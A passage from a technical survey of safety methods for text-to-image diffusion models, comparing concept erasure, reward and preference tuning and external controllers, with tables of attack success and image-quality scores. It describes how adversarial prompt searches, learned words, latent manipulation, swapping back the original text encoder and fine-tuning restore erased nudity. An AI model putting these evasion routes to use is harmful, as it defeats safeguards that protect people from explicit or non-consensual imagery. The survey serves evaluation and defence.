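A method trained against one search should resist that search, so the useful test is whether it also resists other attacks. The table shows attack success for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The "before" column refers to ESD for AdvUnlearn and Receler, UCE for RECE, and the unedited model for STEREO. STEREO's figures come from *BARRIER* (2026), which tested it as a competitor to another erasure method, and the rest come from each method's developers. The tests used different prompts and settings, so rows for different methods aren't comparable.

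| Method | Test attack | Before | After | Was the attack new to the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Prompting4Debugging | 71.3% | 19.7% | No, it uses the same attack error |
| AdvUnlearn | UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.2% | 21.1% | Partly, it also adds a prefix |
| AdvUnlearn | Learned word | – | 39.4% | Yes |
| RECE | Prompting4Debugging | 80.3% | 64.8% | Yes |
| RECE | UnlearnDiffAtk | 79.6% | 65.5% | Yes |
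| RECE | Ring-A-Bell | 33.1% | 13.4% | Yes |
| Receler | Prompting4Debugging | 54.3% | 31.2% | No, it uses nearly the same attack error |
| Receler | Ring-A-Bell | 55.8% | 1.1% | Yes |
| STEREO | Learned word | 94.7% | 4.2% | No, it uses the same technique |
| STEREO | UnlearnDiffAtk | 90.3% | 4.2% | Yes |
| STEREO | Ring-A-Bell | 90.5% | 2.1% | Yes |

The resistance clearly extends to some new attacks, especially those with text that a user could type, but not to all of them. The two attacks that use a model's weights still succeeded against RECE about two-thirds of the time. Receler did much worse on violence than on nudity. Against Receler, Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 59.2% of attempts to bring back violence, compared with 86.0% against ESD.

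Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk an unseen attack because it uses a different error from the attack in their training, but both attacks put extra tokens in front of the prompt. When they trained AdvUnlearn on attacks that replaced the prompt or altered its vectors, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 37% and 45% of attempts, respectively, about twice as often as after training with prefixes. Prefixes may make the search for attacks during training more effective, or much of AdvUnlearn's advantage may come from training on attacks of the same form as the test.

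AdvUnlearn does worse against learned words, which succeeded in 39.4% of attempts in Zhang and colleagues' own test and 66.3% in the one by *BARRIER*. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so the U-Net keeps all its original weights and can still draw a nude without learning anything new. Zhang and colleagues find the result unsurprising because textual inversion can represent objects a model wasn't trained on, but that explanation doesn't work here.

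STEREO trains against learned words and resists them far better, but TINA+, which uses no text, could still recover celebrities it had erased.

The exact rates also depend heavily on who runs the test. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against STEREO 4.2% of the time in one paper and 31.0% in another, *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025). For AdvUnlearn, its developers measured 21.1%, while *BARRIER* reports 3.4%. Differences of a few percentage points between methods therefore mean very little unless the same team tested both in the same way.

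### Safe because it can't draw

A model can also resist attacks because it has lost much of its ability to draw. Zhang and colleagues tested two other erasure methods, ScissorHands and EraseDiff, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against them only 7.0% and 2.1% of the time. But their FIDs were 128.53 and 233.31, and the models produced similar images regardless of the prompt. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) reports a milder version of this failure, in which models with nudity erased can no longer draw a person.

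AdvUnlearn and STEREO avoid anything this extreme, but both have drawbacks. *SuMa* (2025) found that STEREO withstood learned words but reduced image quality, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) found that it seriously damaged concepts the developer wanted to keep. Other methods seemed to have avoided the trade-off by 2025. For example, DES, which Ahn and Jung proposed that year, reduced attack success to about 1% and improved FID.

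DES fine-tunes the text encoder on pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, without searching for attacks. Training moves the vector of each unsafe prompt towards that of a distant safe one, and the vector for "nudity" towards a neutral one. To preserve quality, it also keeps each safe prompt's vector close to its position in the original encoder.

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argued that DES and similar methods seemed to preserve quality only because researchers were using the wrong measures. FID does not take the prompt into account. CLIPScore compares the whole image with the whole text, so it is poor at detecting errors such as two vases instead of three, or a bird's beak in the wrong colour. In one of their examples, the images with these mistakes received higher CLIPScores than the correct ones.

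Yousaf and colleagues instead used a benchmark called TIFA, which turns each prompt into questions about the image. For "a small blue book sitting on a large red book", the questions might include what colour the smaller book is and which book is on top. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly from the image. They generated one image for each of 4,081 prompts and had Qwen-3-32B, a model that can read images, answer 25,829 questions about them.

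They also ran GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number and colour. The last column of the table averages attack success, measured with NudeNet, over five sets of prompts, four from attack tools and one from I2P. SAGE is the team's own method.

| Model | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 67.6% |
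| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 | 18.1% |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 | 7.4% |

DES lost 4.7 points on TIFA, although its FID improved. It lost 13 points on questions about food but only about one on those about spatial relations. Attacks succeeded least often against AdvUnlearn, but it lost 13.2 points overall and 19.1 on counting. The differences were larger on longer prompts. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the unedited model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0.

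The damage is real, and FID didn't detect it for DES. But "illusion" is too strong a word, because CLIPScore ranks the models in the table in the same order as TIFA, and FID got visibly worse for AdvUnlearn and STEREO. Still, a CLIPScore drop from 26.5 to 25.5 looks negligible, and the average doesn't show a developer that the model has become bad at drawing food.

Which method does more harm also depends on which of the two detailed benchmarks is used. STEREO scores 6.8 points higher than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but 7.5 points lower on GenEval. A developer choosing between the two methods would have to test them on the kinds of prompts its users write.

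### Why the text encoder loses detail

DES and AdvUnlearn both change the text encoder, so Yousaf and colleagues looked at what happened to the vectors of harmless prompts. They scaled each vector z to length 1, took the average z̄ of all B vectors, and measured the spread around it:

S = (1/B) Σ ‖z − z̄‖²

The spread ratio is S for the edited encoder divided by S for the original. Suppose there are only two prompts and the original encoder gives them vectors at right angles. Each vector's squared distance from their average is 0.5, so S is 0.5. If editing narrows the angle to 60 degrees, S falls to 0.25 and the ratio is 0.5. The U-Net then has to generate different images from vectors that are more similar.

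The spread ratio was 0.80 for DES and 0.72 for AdvUnlearn, matching the order of their TIFA scores. The same pattern appeared within DES, where food prompts had the lowest ratio, 0.68. Across TIFA's categories, those with lower spread ratios tended to lose more of their TIFA score (correlation −0.86).

The edits also changed which prompts were close to one another. For every prompt, the team listed the nearest neighbours before and after editing, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on either. DES averaged 0.52 on this measure, where 1 means identical lists. Categories with less overlap lost more on TIFA, with a correlation of −0.90. The researchers call the shrinking and the reshuffling together "semantic collapse".

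These correlations cover only a few methods and categories, and they can't show that the collapse caused the lost detail. The collapse also can't explain all of the losses in the table. STEREO and MACE lost 6.4 and 13.7 points on TIFA, even though they change the U-Net and leave the text encoder as it was, so their spread ratio is 1 by definition.

### SAGE

For methods that do edit the text encoder, Yousaf and colleagues could test their explanation by preventing the collapse. SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) is DES with two additional penalties. One applies whenever the spread falls below the original encoder's:

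spread penalty = max(0, S_original − S_edited)

The other takes each prompt's 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder and compares how similar each pair was before and after the edit. The penalty is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of similarities, so it is small when prompts that were especially close remain especially close.

Preserving these similarities can also preserve a way to generate nudity, since the vectors for even harmless prompts may point slightly in its direction. SAGE therefore adds the vector for "nudity" to each edited vector before comparing the pairs. Without this step, the Ring-A-Bell attack's success rate rose from 2.8% to 14.0%.

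Yousaf and colleagues then tried each penalty on its own:

| Version | TIFA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| DES with the spread penalty | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| DES with the neighbour penalty | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| SAGE (both) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

This is much better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the geometry and the detail came back. The neighbour penalty restored more detail than the spread penalty, and on its own it almost matched the unedited model's TIFA score of 76.3. Adding the spread penalty lowered TIFA slightly and made the model a little safer.

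SAGE shows that most of the detail lost with DES was avoidable. For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a developer can block nearly all the tested prompts while losing about one point on TIFA. The result was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time on average, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 30.8%, and TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7. SAGE does not report results for FLUX or other recent transformer models.

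The main safety tests used ready-made attack prompts, which are easier to resist than prompts written against SAGE. Yousaf and colleagues also ran U3-Attack, which has access to the model's internals. It succeeded in 1.3% to 2.3% of attempts against SAGE, depending on the classifier, compared with 84.5% to 95.5% against the unedited model. But this attack looks for innocent-looking text whose vector matches that of an explicit phrase. If it uses SAGE's encoder, SAGE has already moved the phrase's vector somewhere safe, so even a perfect match should produce a safe picture. If it uses the original encoder, it isn't really adapted to SAGE. A harder test would search for any input that makes the U-Net draw a nude. Learned words, which did well against AdvUnlearn, would be an obvious first choice.

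SAGE is still a promising result for a hosted service, where users can't choose the vectors and the company can add filters. But it offers little evidence about the harder trade-off that Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found in 2025, when the methods that came closest to destroying a concept also did the most damage to unrelated ones. SAGE leaves the original U-Net unchanged, so the U-Net can still draw everything it could before.

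Yousaf and colleagues didn't test whether SAGE survives fine-tuning, but someone with the model's files could simply put the original text encoder back.

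## 2023 to 2026: safety tuning with rewards and preferences

Erasure methods start from a list of words and change what the model generates for those words. In another approach, a person or a program scores finished pictures, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Developers already used this kind of reinforcement learning on chatbots, and in 2023 researchers adapted it to image models. They first used it to make pictures look better and follow the prompt more closely, and it was applied to safety later.

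### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually requires the probability of each output, so that training can raise or lower it. Nobody can compute this probability for a finished picture from a diffusion model, because too many paths lead from noise to the same picture. But it is easy to calculate for a single denoising step. The network's prediction sets an average for the next latent and the sampler adds a little random noise, so the next latent follows a bell curve around that average.

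Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used this to treat every step as a decision. They called the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). At each step, the model has the prompt, the step number and the current latent, and its decision is the next latent. The reward r arrives only at the end, when a program scores the finished picture. Training then changes the weights in the direction

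Σ ∇log P(next latent | current latent, prompt) × r

where the sum runs over all the steps. Suppose that at one step the average for one number was 0.50, and the random noise took it to 0.53. A high reward moves the average towards 0.53, and a negative reward moves it away. One picture says little about whether 0.53 was a good choice, but over thousands of pictures, the choices that tend to precede high scores become more likely.

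Any program that returns a number can supply the reward. Black and colleagues tried image file size as one reward and a predictor of visual appeal, trained on 176,000 human ratings, as another. To reward prompt-following, they had LLaVA, a model that can read images, describe each picture, then measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

In the same month, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) proposed nearly the same method in *DPOK*, with a reward learned from human ratings. They warned that a model can overfit to its reward and lose skills that the reward doesn't measure. To prevent this, they penalised the KL divergence between the tuned and original models at each step. This divergence measures how much the models' probability distributions differ. When both models add the same amount of random noise, it equals the squared distance between the distributions' averages, divided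 by twice the variance of the noise. The penalty serves much the same purpose as the terms that protect unrelated concepts in erasure methods.

A third method from 2023, Diffusion-DPO, does without a separate reward. It trains on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. As Liu, Chen and colleagues explain in *AlignGuard* (2024), it compares the errors that the tuned model and the original make when they predict the noise in each picture:

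training error = −log σ(−β × [(e_tuned − e_original for the preferred picture) − (e_tuned − e_original for the rejected picture)])

Here e is the error in the noise prediction, β sets how strongly differences count, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the training error is 0.69. If tuning lowers e from 0.10 to 0.08 for the preferred picture and raises it from 0.10 to 0.13 for the rejected one, the bracket becomes −0.05 and, with β at 20, the training error falls to 0.31. The model could reach the same training error without improving on the preferred picture if e for the rejected one rose to 0.15.

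### Why prompt-following conflicts with safety

DDPO's reward for prompt-following depends on how closely LLaVA's description of an image matches the prompt. If a user asks for a nude photograph of an actress, the best match is a picture that shows one, so the reward would train the model to fulfil such requests more reliably. A developer could leave unsafe prompts out of the training, but then the model would not be trained to handle them.

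Reversing the reward for unsafe prompts doesn't work either. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by penalising any match between a picture and its unsafe prompt. NudeNet's average score on nudity prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49. The model had learned to draw structureless images that matched no prompt. A useful reward also has to specify what the model should draw instead, much as concept ablation needs an anchor concept.

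### AlignGuard

AlignGuard, which Liu and colleagues first called SafetyDPO, supplies a safe picture for every unsafe prompt. They began with 723 harmful concepts in the same seven categories as I2P, from hate to illegal activity. A language model wrote prompts around each concept, then rewrote every prompt to remove the harm while keeping as much of the scene as possible. The image model generated a picture from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs without human labelling, and 15,690 of those pairs were used for training.

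Diffusion-DPO then trains on each pair twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt, and the safe picture is preferred both times. Training with the unsafe prompt teaches the model to ignore the harmful part of a request, while training with the safe prompt helps it keep following ordinary prompts. When Liu and colleagues instead used a black picture as the preferred response, like a chatbot's refusal, the model produced three times as many inappropriate images and its FID rose from 70.96 to 85.38.

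A single LoRA trained on all categories did poorly, so the team trained one per category and merged them. They ran 100 unsafe prompts through the model with each LoRA and recorded how strongly each of the LoRA's units responded. For each unit, the merged LoRA takes the weights from whichever category's LoRA responded most strongly on the largest number of prompts. With the merged LoRA, 4% to 9% of images in each category were inappropriate, compared with 16% to 22% with the single LoRA.

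The categories overlap more than one would expect from their names. The LoRA for hate cut the share of inappropriate images on sexual prompts from 54% to 11%, while the one for sexual content cut it only to 16%.

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They counted an image as inappropriate using NudeNet and Q16, a broader classifier built on CLIP. The erasure methods received either the seven category names or all 723 concepts:

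| Method | Concepts | Inappropriate, team's own prompts | Inappropriate, I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 51% | 36% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| ESD-u | 7 | 22% | 25% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| ESD-u | 723 | 10% | 18% | 117.3 | 19.0 |
| UCE | 7 | 33% | 30% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| UCE | 723 | 2% | 25% | 245.4 | 3.1 |
| AlignGuard | 723 | 7% | 11% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

With 723 concepts, UCE scored 2% on the team's prompts because it could barely draw anything. AlignGuard was safer on I2P and did little damage. The I2P results are a better guide than the first column, which favors AlignGuard because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, while the erasure methods were given only words. AlignGuard also cut inappropriate images from 41% to 6% on 200 concepts it hadn't trained on. The side effects were larger on SDXL, where FID rose from 68.90 to 75.20.

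AlignGuard did much less well in a later test. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) retrained it on their own dataset in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and the share of inappropriate images on I2P fell only from 38.0% to 32.6%. With SDXL, the share fell from 31.2% to 29.6%, and the predicted visual appeal of ordinary pictures dropped from 5.90 to 5.37.

The training data probably explains much of the difference. Safe latent diffusion, which needs no training, scored about the same in both teams' tests (19% and 18%). Lei and colleagues' dataset simulates 1,000 users with different tolerances and marks the violent picture as preferred when a user accepts violence. They don't say how they handled these pairs when retraining AlignGuard. If they left them in, some pairs trained the model toward violent pictures while others trained it away from them. Their own method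 uses almost the same training error but also gives the model a description of the user. It scored 11.9% with the strictest user profile. At the least, AlignGuard's results depend heavily on how a developer builds the pairs.

### SafeDiffusion-R1

AlignGuard's pairs stay fixed while the model changes. Kumar and colleagues argue that training should instead respond to the model's current output. Their method, SafeDiffusion-R1, published in May 2026, generates new pictures throughout training and scores them with a reward that steers unsafe prompts towards safety.

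The reward uses HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, with all vectors scaled to length 1. Kumar and colleagues averaged the vectors of a few safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of a few unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the safe direction v. If a prompt's vector z points away from v, the reward for an image with vector x is

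r = x · z′, where z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and the team used 0.5. For other prompts, the reward is the ordinary match, x · z. Only the reward uses the steered vector. The image model still receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce a safe picture from an unsafe prompt.

In an example with two-number vectors, the first number measures safety, so v is (1, 0). An unsafe prompt has the vector (−0.28, 0.96). An unsafe image matches it exactly, and a safe version of the same scene has the vector (0.28, 0.96). Ordinary matching scores the unsafe image 1.00 and the safe one 0.84. Steering changes the target to about (0.22, 0.97), so the unsafe image scores 0.87 and the safe one almost 1.00.

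To turn rewards into training signals, Kumar and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. The image model draws several pictures for the same prompt, 16 in the main experiments, and GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures get rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Their average is 0.4. The squared differences from the average are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025, so the standard deviation is about 0.158. Dividing each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes the denoising steps behind the last two pictures more likely and those behind the first two less likely.

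If all four rewards were ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same. Otherwise, rewards for unsafe prompts, which differ in scale from those for harmless ones, could dominate the training. Because advantages are relative within a group, the least explicit picture gets a positive advantage even when every picture is explicit. GRPO limits how far each update can go, and a KL penalty discourages drift.

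Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 without training images, using about 1,900 nudity prompts and 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. They report that the share of images from I2P prompts that Q16 classified as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, and that NudeNet's detections fell from 646 to 15. The GenEval score, which measures whether a picture shows the right objects, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%.

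No single model achieved all of these results. The model with 18.07% inappropriate content had 31 nudity detections. The model with 15 detections used only unsafe phrases in its reward, and 33.43% of its images were inappropriate. Most of the difference in detections came from feet, bellies and armpits. If only female breasts, genitals and buttocks count, both models had 3 detections, compared with 258 for the unedited model. The first model is therefore clearly better, despite having more detections overall.

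Although the model was trained mainly to avoid nudity, it also produced fewer inappropriate images in other categories of harm. For violent prompts, the rate fell from 46.3% to 17.3%. This may be partly because the safe phrases also mention violence, gore and weapons, so the reward covers more than the unsafe prompts do. The rates for harassment and illegal activity fell less, to 25.1% and 26.0%, and the erasure method Receler did better on both.

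The GenEval gain comes largely from training on harmless prompts that closely resembled the test. A model trained only on nudity prompts scored 44.12%, still slightly above the original model. RECE scored 38.36%.

FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, compared with 40.73 for ESD and 37.41 for UCE. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on generated pictures and say it reflects a shift in style more than a loss of quality. They may be right, but ordinary prompts now produce noticeably different pictures, and the team collected no human ratings to show whether people like them. HPSv2 scores can't settle the question, because the model was trained to raise them.

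### Controllers outside the model

In *SafeCtrl*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection to AlignGuard, that changing the whole model can alter parts of a picture that were already safe. They left Stable Diffusion 2.1 unchanged and trained an add-on that looks for unsafe regions as the picture forms. Inside those regions, the add-on replaces the output of cross-attention with a safer version learned from pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. NudeNet's detections on I2P fell from 586 to 55. The team's main comparison leaves out AlignGuard, so it doesn't show how much AlignGuard harms safe regions.

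Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, also leave the image model frozen. They train a small controller with reinforcement learning to set how strongly to intervene during sampling. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it acts at every fifth step. A second small network, the probe, estimates how unsafe the finished picture will be. The controller takes this estimate and statistics about the latent and the noise prediction, and outputs a number *a* between 0 and 1.

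The sampler then weakens the part of the prompt's influence that points in the same direction as an unsafe text. For each number in the noise prediction, it compares how far the prompt and the unsafe text move the prediction away from the one for no prompt. If both move it the same way, and the unsafe text moves it by at least 0.05, d is the smaller of the two movements. Otherwise d is zero. The correction is

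new guided prediction = guided prediction − 3 × a × d

In the earlier example, the predictions were 0.20 for no prompt, 0.30 for the prompt and 0.35 for the unsafe text. The movements are 0.10 and 0.15, so d is 0.10. With a at its maximum of 1, the guided prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the same as lowering an ordinary sampler's guidance scale from 7.5 to 4.5. Safe latent diffusion at medium strength gave −0.175 for the same numbers. Han and Lee's controller is far gentler, and in this example it weakens the push towards nudity without reversing it.

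During training, the controller receives a reward whenever the probe's estimate of harm falls, and a small penalty for intervening or for moving the latent far from its usual path. A final reward favours pictures that are attractive, safe and close to the prompt. For unsafe prompts, safety and prompt-following therefore conflict again, although safety has twice the weight.

On I2P prompts, the controller reduced inappropriate images from 41% to 21% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 44% to 23% with Stable Diffusion 3. SAFREE, another safeguard that does not change the model's weights, did equally well on both. The controller did slightly better on prompts from four attack tools, with 17% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared with 20% for SAFREE. FID rose only from 14.43 to 15.76.

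Anyone with the weights can leave the controller out, which also limits what Han and Lee's most demanding tests can show. In one, generation starts with a harmless prompt, and an attacker switches to an unsafe one partway through and alters the latent. When the switch came halfway, the rate of inappropriate images was 72% without protection, 58% with safe latent diffusion and 33% with the controller. In another test, the attacker optimised changes to the latent against the probe and the controller together and succeeded 35% of the time. These are good tests of the mechanism, but anyone who can alter the latent on their own computer can also delete the controller, and users of a hosted service normally can't do either.

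### How reward tuning compares with erasure

For nudity alone, reward tuning has no clear advantage. On the narrower count of exposed body parts, SafeDiffusion-R1 had 3 detections, far fewer than RECE's 12, but AdvUnlearn had 2. These comparisons are rough. Kumar and colleagues' table gives the same total detections for concept ablation (838) and UCE (182) as Lu, Wang and colleagues' test, but the unedited model had 646 detections in the former and 743 in the latter.

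Training with rewards or pairs of pictures can cover a whole category of harm, such as violence or harassment, including prompts with no obviously harmful words. A developer can't easily list every word that might produce such images, and methods such as UCE break down when the list grows to hundreds. But Liu and colleagues didn't test MACE or SPEED, which are designed for long lists, so their table compares tuning with erasure methods that were already known to scale badly.

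The methods are harder to rank by their side effects. A reward can improve a model while making it safer. SafeDiffusion-R1, for example, raised its model's score on two-object prompts from 39.65% to 61.36%. Erasure has no comparable way to teach new skills. However, none of the three teams used TIFA, the test that had revealed lost detail in models with good FIDs, so AlignGuard and the controller may have done more damage than their scores show.

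Reward tuning also depends more on automatic judges. ESD and UCE get their training targets from the original model, and researchers use a judge only to measure the result. With a reward, the judge's mistakes become part of the training. SafeDiffusion-R1's judge is a version of CLIP, so it could miss the kinds of explicit pictures that got past Stable Diffusion's CLIP-based output filter. AlignGuard has no such judge, but it relies on a language model to write and clean up the prompts, and on the assumption that the resulting pictures are harmful or safe as intended.

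Measuring safety with a judge that wasn't used in training can reveal this problem. Han and Lee trained the controller with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool, then tested it with Q16. The share of inappropriate images was 20% with Q16 and 21% with the training judges, so the controller probably hadn't just learned to fool the training judges. But image classifiers can't recognise NCII, so a reward can only discourage nudity in general.

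The three methods have gone through very different amounts of testing against people trying to get around them:

| Method | Prompts from attack tools | Attacks on the safeguard's internals | Fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard | Inappropriate images fell from 43–67% to 7–12% | Unclear | Not tested |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Han and Lee's controller | Fell from 49% to 17% | Up to 35% succeeded | Not tested |

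AlignGuard's entry is unclear because Liu and colleagues don't say how they used Prompting4Debugging, one of their four attack tools. It can search for prompts using the internals of the protected model, but they may have only reused prompts that worked on the original model. They also didn't test learned words, which worked well against most erasure methods. Kumar and colleagues showed that SafeDiffusion-R1 stays safe with nine different samplers. This is useful because changing the sampler brought back some concepts erased with UCE and ESD, but it doesn't show whether a search could find prompts that defeat the tuning.

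The most important missing test for AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 is whether their safety training survives further fine-tuning. This matters little for the controller, which people can remove without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues recommend merging AlignGuard's LoRA into the weights and releasing only the merged model. This can't protect Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original weights are already public. It could help with a new model, but AlignGuard's LoRA is a small change, and SafeDiffusion-R1 trains fewer than 0.3% as many parameters as the model contains and penalizes moving far from the original. Both methods preserve image quality partly by staying close to the original model, which can still produce unsafe images, so a short round of further training may be enough to restore that ability.

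## 2024 to 2026: fine-tuning restores erased concepts

Most of the evidence on how safeguards hold up under further training comes from concept erasure, where most methods hold up poorly. Fine-tuning can restore an erased concept by accident or on purpose. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an edited model on pictures of their dog may unintentionally bring back its ability to draw nudes, while someone who wants that ability back may train the model on nude pictures. Erasure persistence means that an erased concept stays suppressed after someone fine-tunes the model on something else. A method can do well on persistence and still fail against someone who trains the model on the concept itself.

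### Accidental revival

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the edited models on other material of the same general kind to see whether the concepts returned. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. They also erased the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and four kinds of unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). The table shows how often an automatic judge found the erased concept in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after fine-tuning.

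| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| ScissorHands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
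| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. SDD has no result for unsafe content because the edited model could no longer draw anything. SalUn and ScissorHands look for the weights that matter most to the concept and fine-tune those.

The most surprising result is that fine-tuning EraseDiff models on other objects brought the erased ones back almost completely. The prompt-search attack UnlearnDiffAtk had succeeded against EraseDiff only 2.1% of the time when the erased concept was nudity. So how well a method resists adversarial prompts is a poor guide to whether its erasure survives fine-tuning.

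Some of the small changes mean little. SalUn had barely erased the objects, and UCE had left most of the unsafe content in place, so fine-tuning had little to restore. MACE's rise on Iron Man is about as large as the variation between runs.

UCE held up on the other three tasks. Its celebrity score may overstate how well its erasure lasts, because in the SPEED comparison a model with 100 people erased by UCE could hardly draw the celebrities it was supposed to keep. But UCE does little damage when it erases a few objects, and those stayed erased too. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasure lasts because its formula maps the unwanted name directly to a broader concept such as "a person", whereas MACE mostly redirects the surrounding words and then relies on further training. They found no revival when they fine-tuned UCE's model with LoRA, and a little when they trained every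 weight.

A little fine-tuning can bring back erased concepts. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 updates on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing them back. Erasing more concepts made revival worse with ESD but had no visible effect on revival with the other six methods.

Sometimes a fine-tuned model drew the erased concept when the prompt didn't ask for it. One model that was supposed to have forgotten cars drew a car when prompted for an airplane, a concept it was supposed to keep. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD. A user could therefore get a forbidden picture without typing a forbidden word, and a prompt filter wouldn't help.

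Other celebrities are fairly similar to the erased ones. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) varied how similar the training concepts were to the erased one. For each erased concept, they had GPT-4o list ten others in five levels of decreasing similarity. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They made 50 pictures of each with Stable Diffusion 3 and trained the edited model on one concept after another. Since a picture of a golf club may well include a ball, they used negative prompts to keep balls out and a classifier to discard pictures that still contained one.

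The next table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, before fine-tuning and after all ten rounds. All the edited models started from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Brad Pitt | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98% | 100% | 68% | 95% |
| ESD | 0% → 54% | 18% → 100% | 3% → 54% | 24% → 73% |
| MACE | 0% → 15% | 28% → 49% | 4% → 33% | 16% → 70% |
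| UCE | 1% → 11% | 0% → 5% | 4% → 24% | – |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 22% | – | 0% → 61% |
| Selective Amnesia | – | – | 6% → 33% | 64% → 94% |

UCE again did comparatively well, and ESD again did badly. The nudity column is the most worrying. MACE and Receler kept golf balls mostly suppressed, but nudity came back in well over half of the images. Most of the increase happened early. After four of the ten concepts, or only 200 pictures, MACE was already at 68% and Receler at 53%. The nudity test used just 20 I2P prompts, so the exact figures are rough, but a rise from 0% to 61% is far too large to be noise.

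George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier recognises it often enough and the CLIPScore comes within 0.02 of the unedited model's. MACE and Receler pass the nudity test under this rule because their CLIPScores stayed low. This is a bad rule for a safety test, because a picture can be explicit even if it doesn't match the rest of the prompt.

### Why unrelated pictures can undo an edit

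Suriyakumar's team tried to explain revival with a model simple enough for a proof. In place of a large network, it has a single matrix W, which multiplies the noisy image to give the noise prediction. Certain directions in image space stand for the erased concept, and erasure has set W to zero along them. With a and b as the factors that scale the picture and the noise, fine-tuning then obeys two lower bounds:

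pull on W along the erased directions ≥ 2b√γ

resulting change in W ≥ 2b√γ / (a²v + b²)

Here γ measures how much the directions of the fine-tuning weight updates overlap with the erased directions, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). v is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along the erased directions.

Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.6 and γ is 0.04. The pull is at least 2 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.24. If v is 1, the change in W is also at least 0.24. If the new pictures hardly vary along the erased directions, so that v is 0.01 for example, the minimum change rises to 0.24 / 0.3664, or about 0.66. A small overlap can therefore cause a large change. In a network with millions of weights, two tasks will probably overlap at least slightly.

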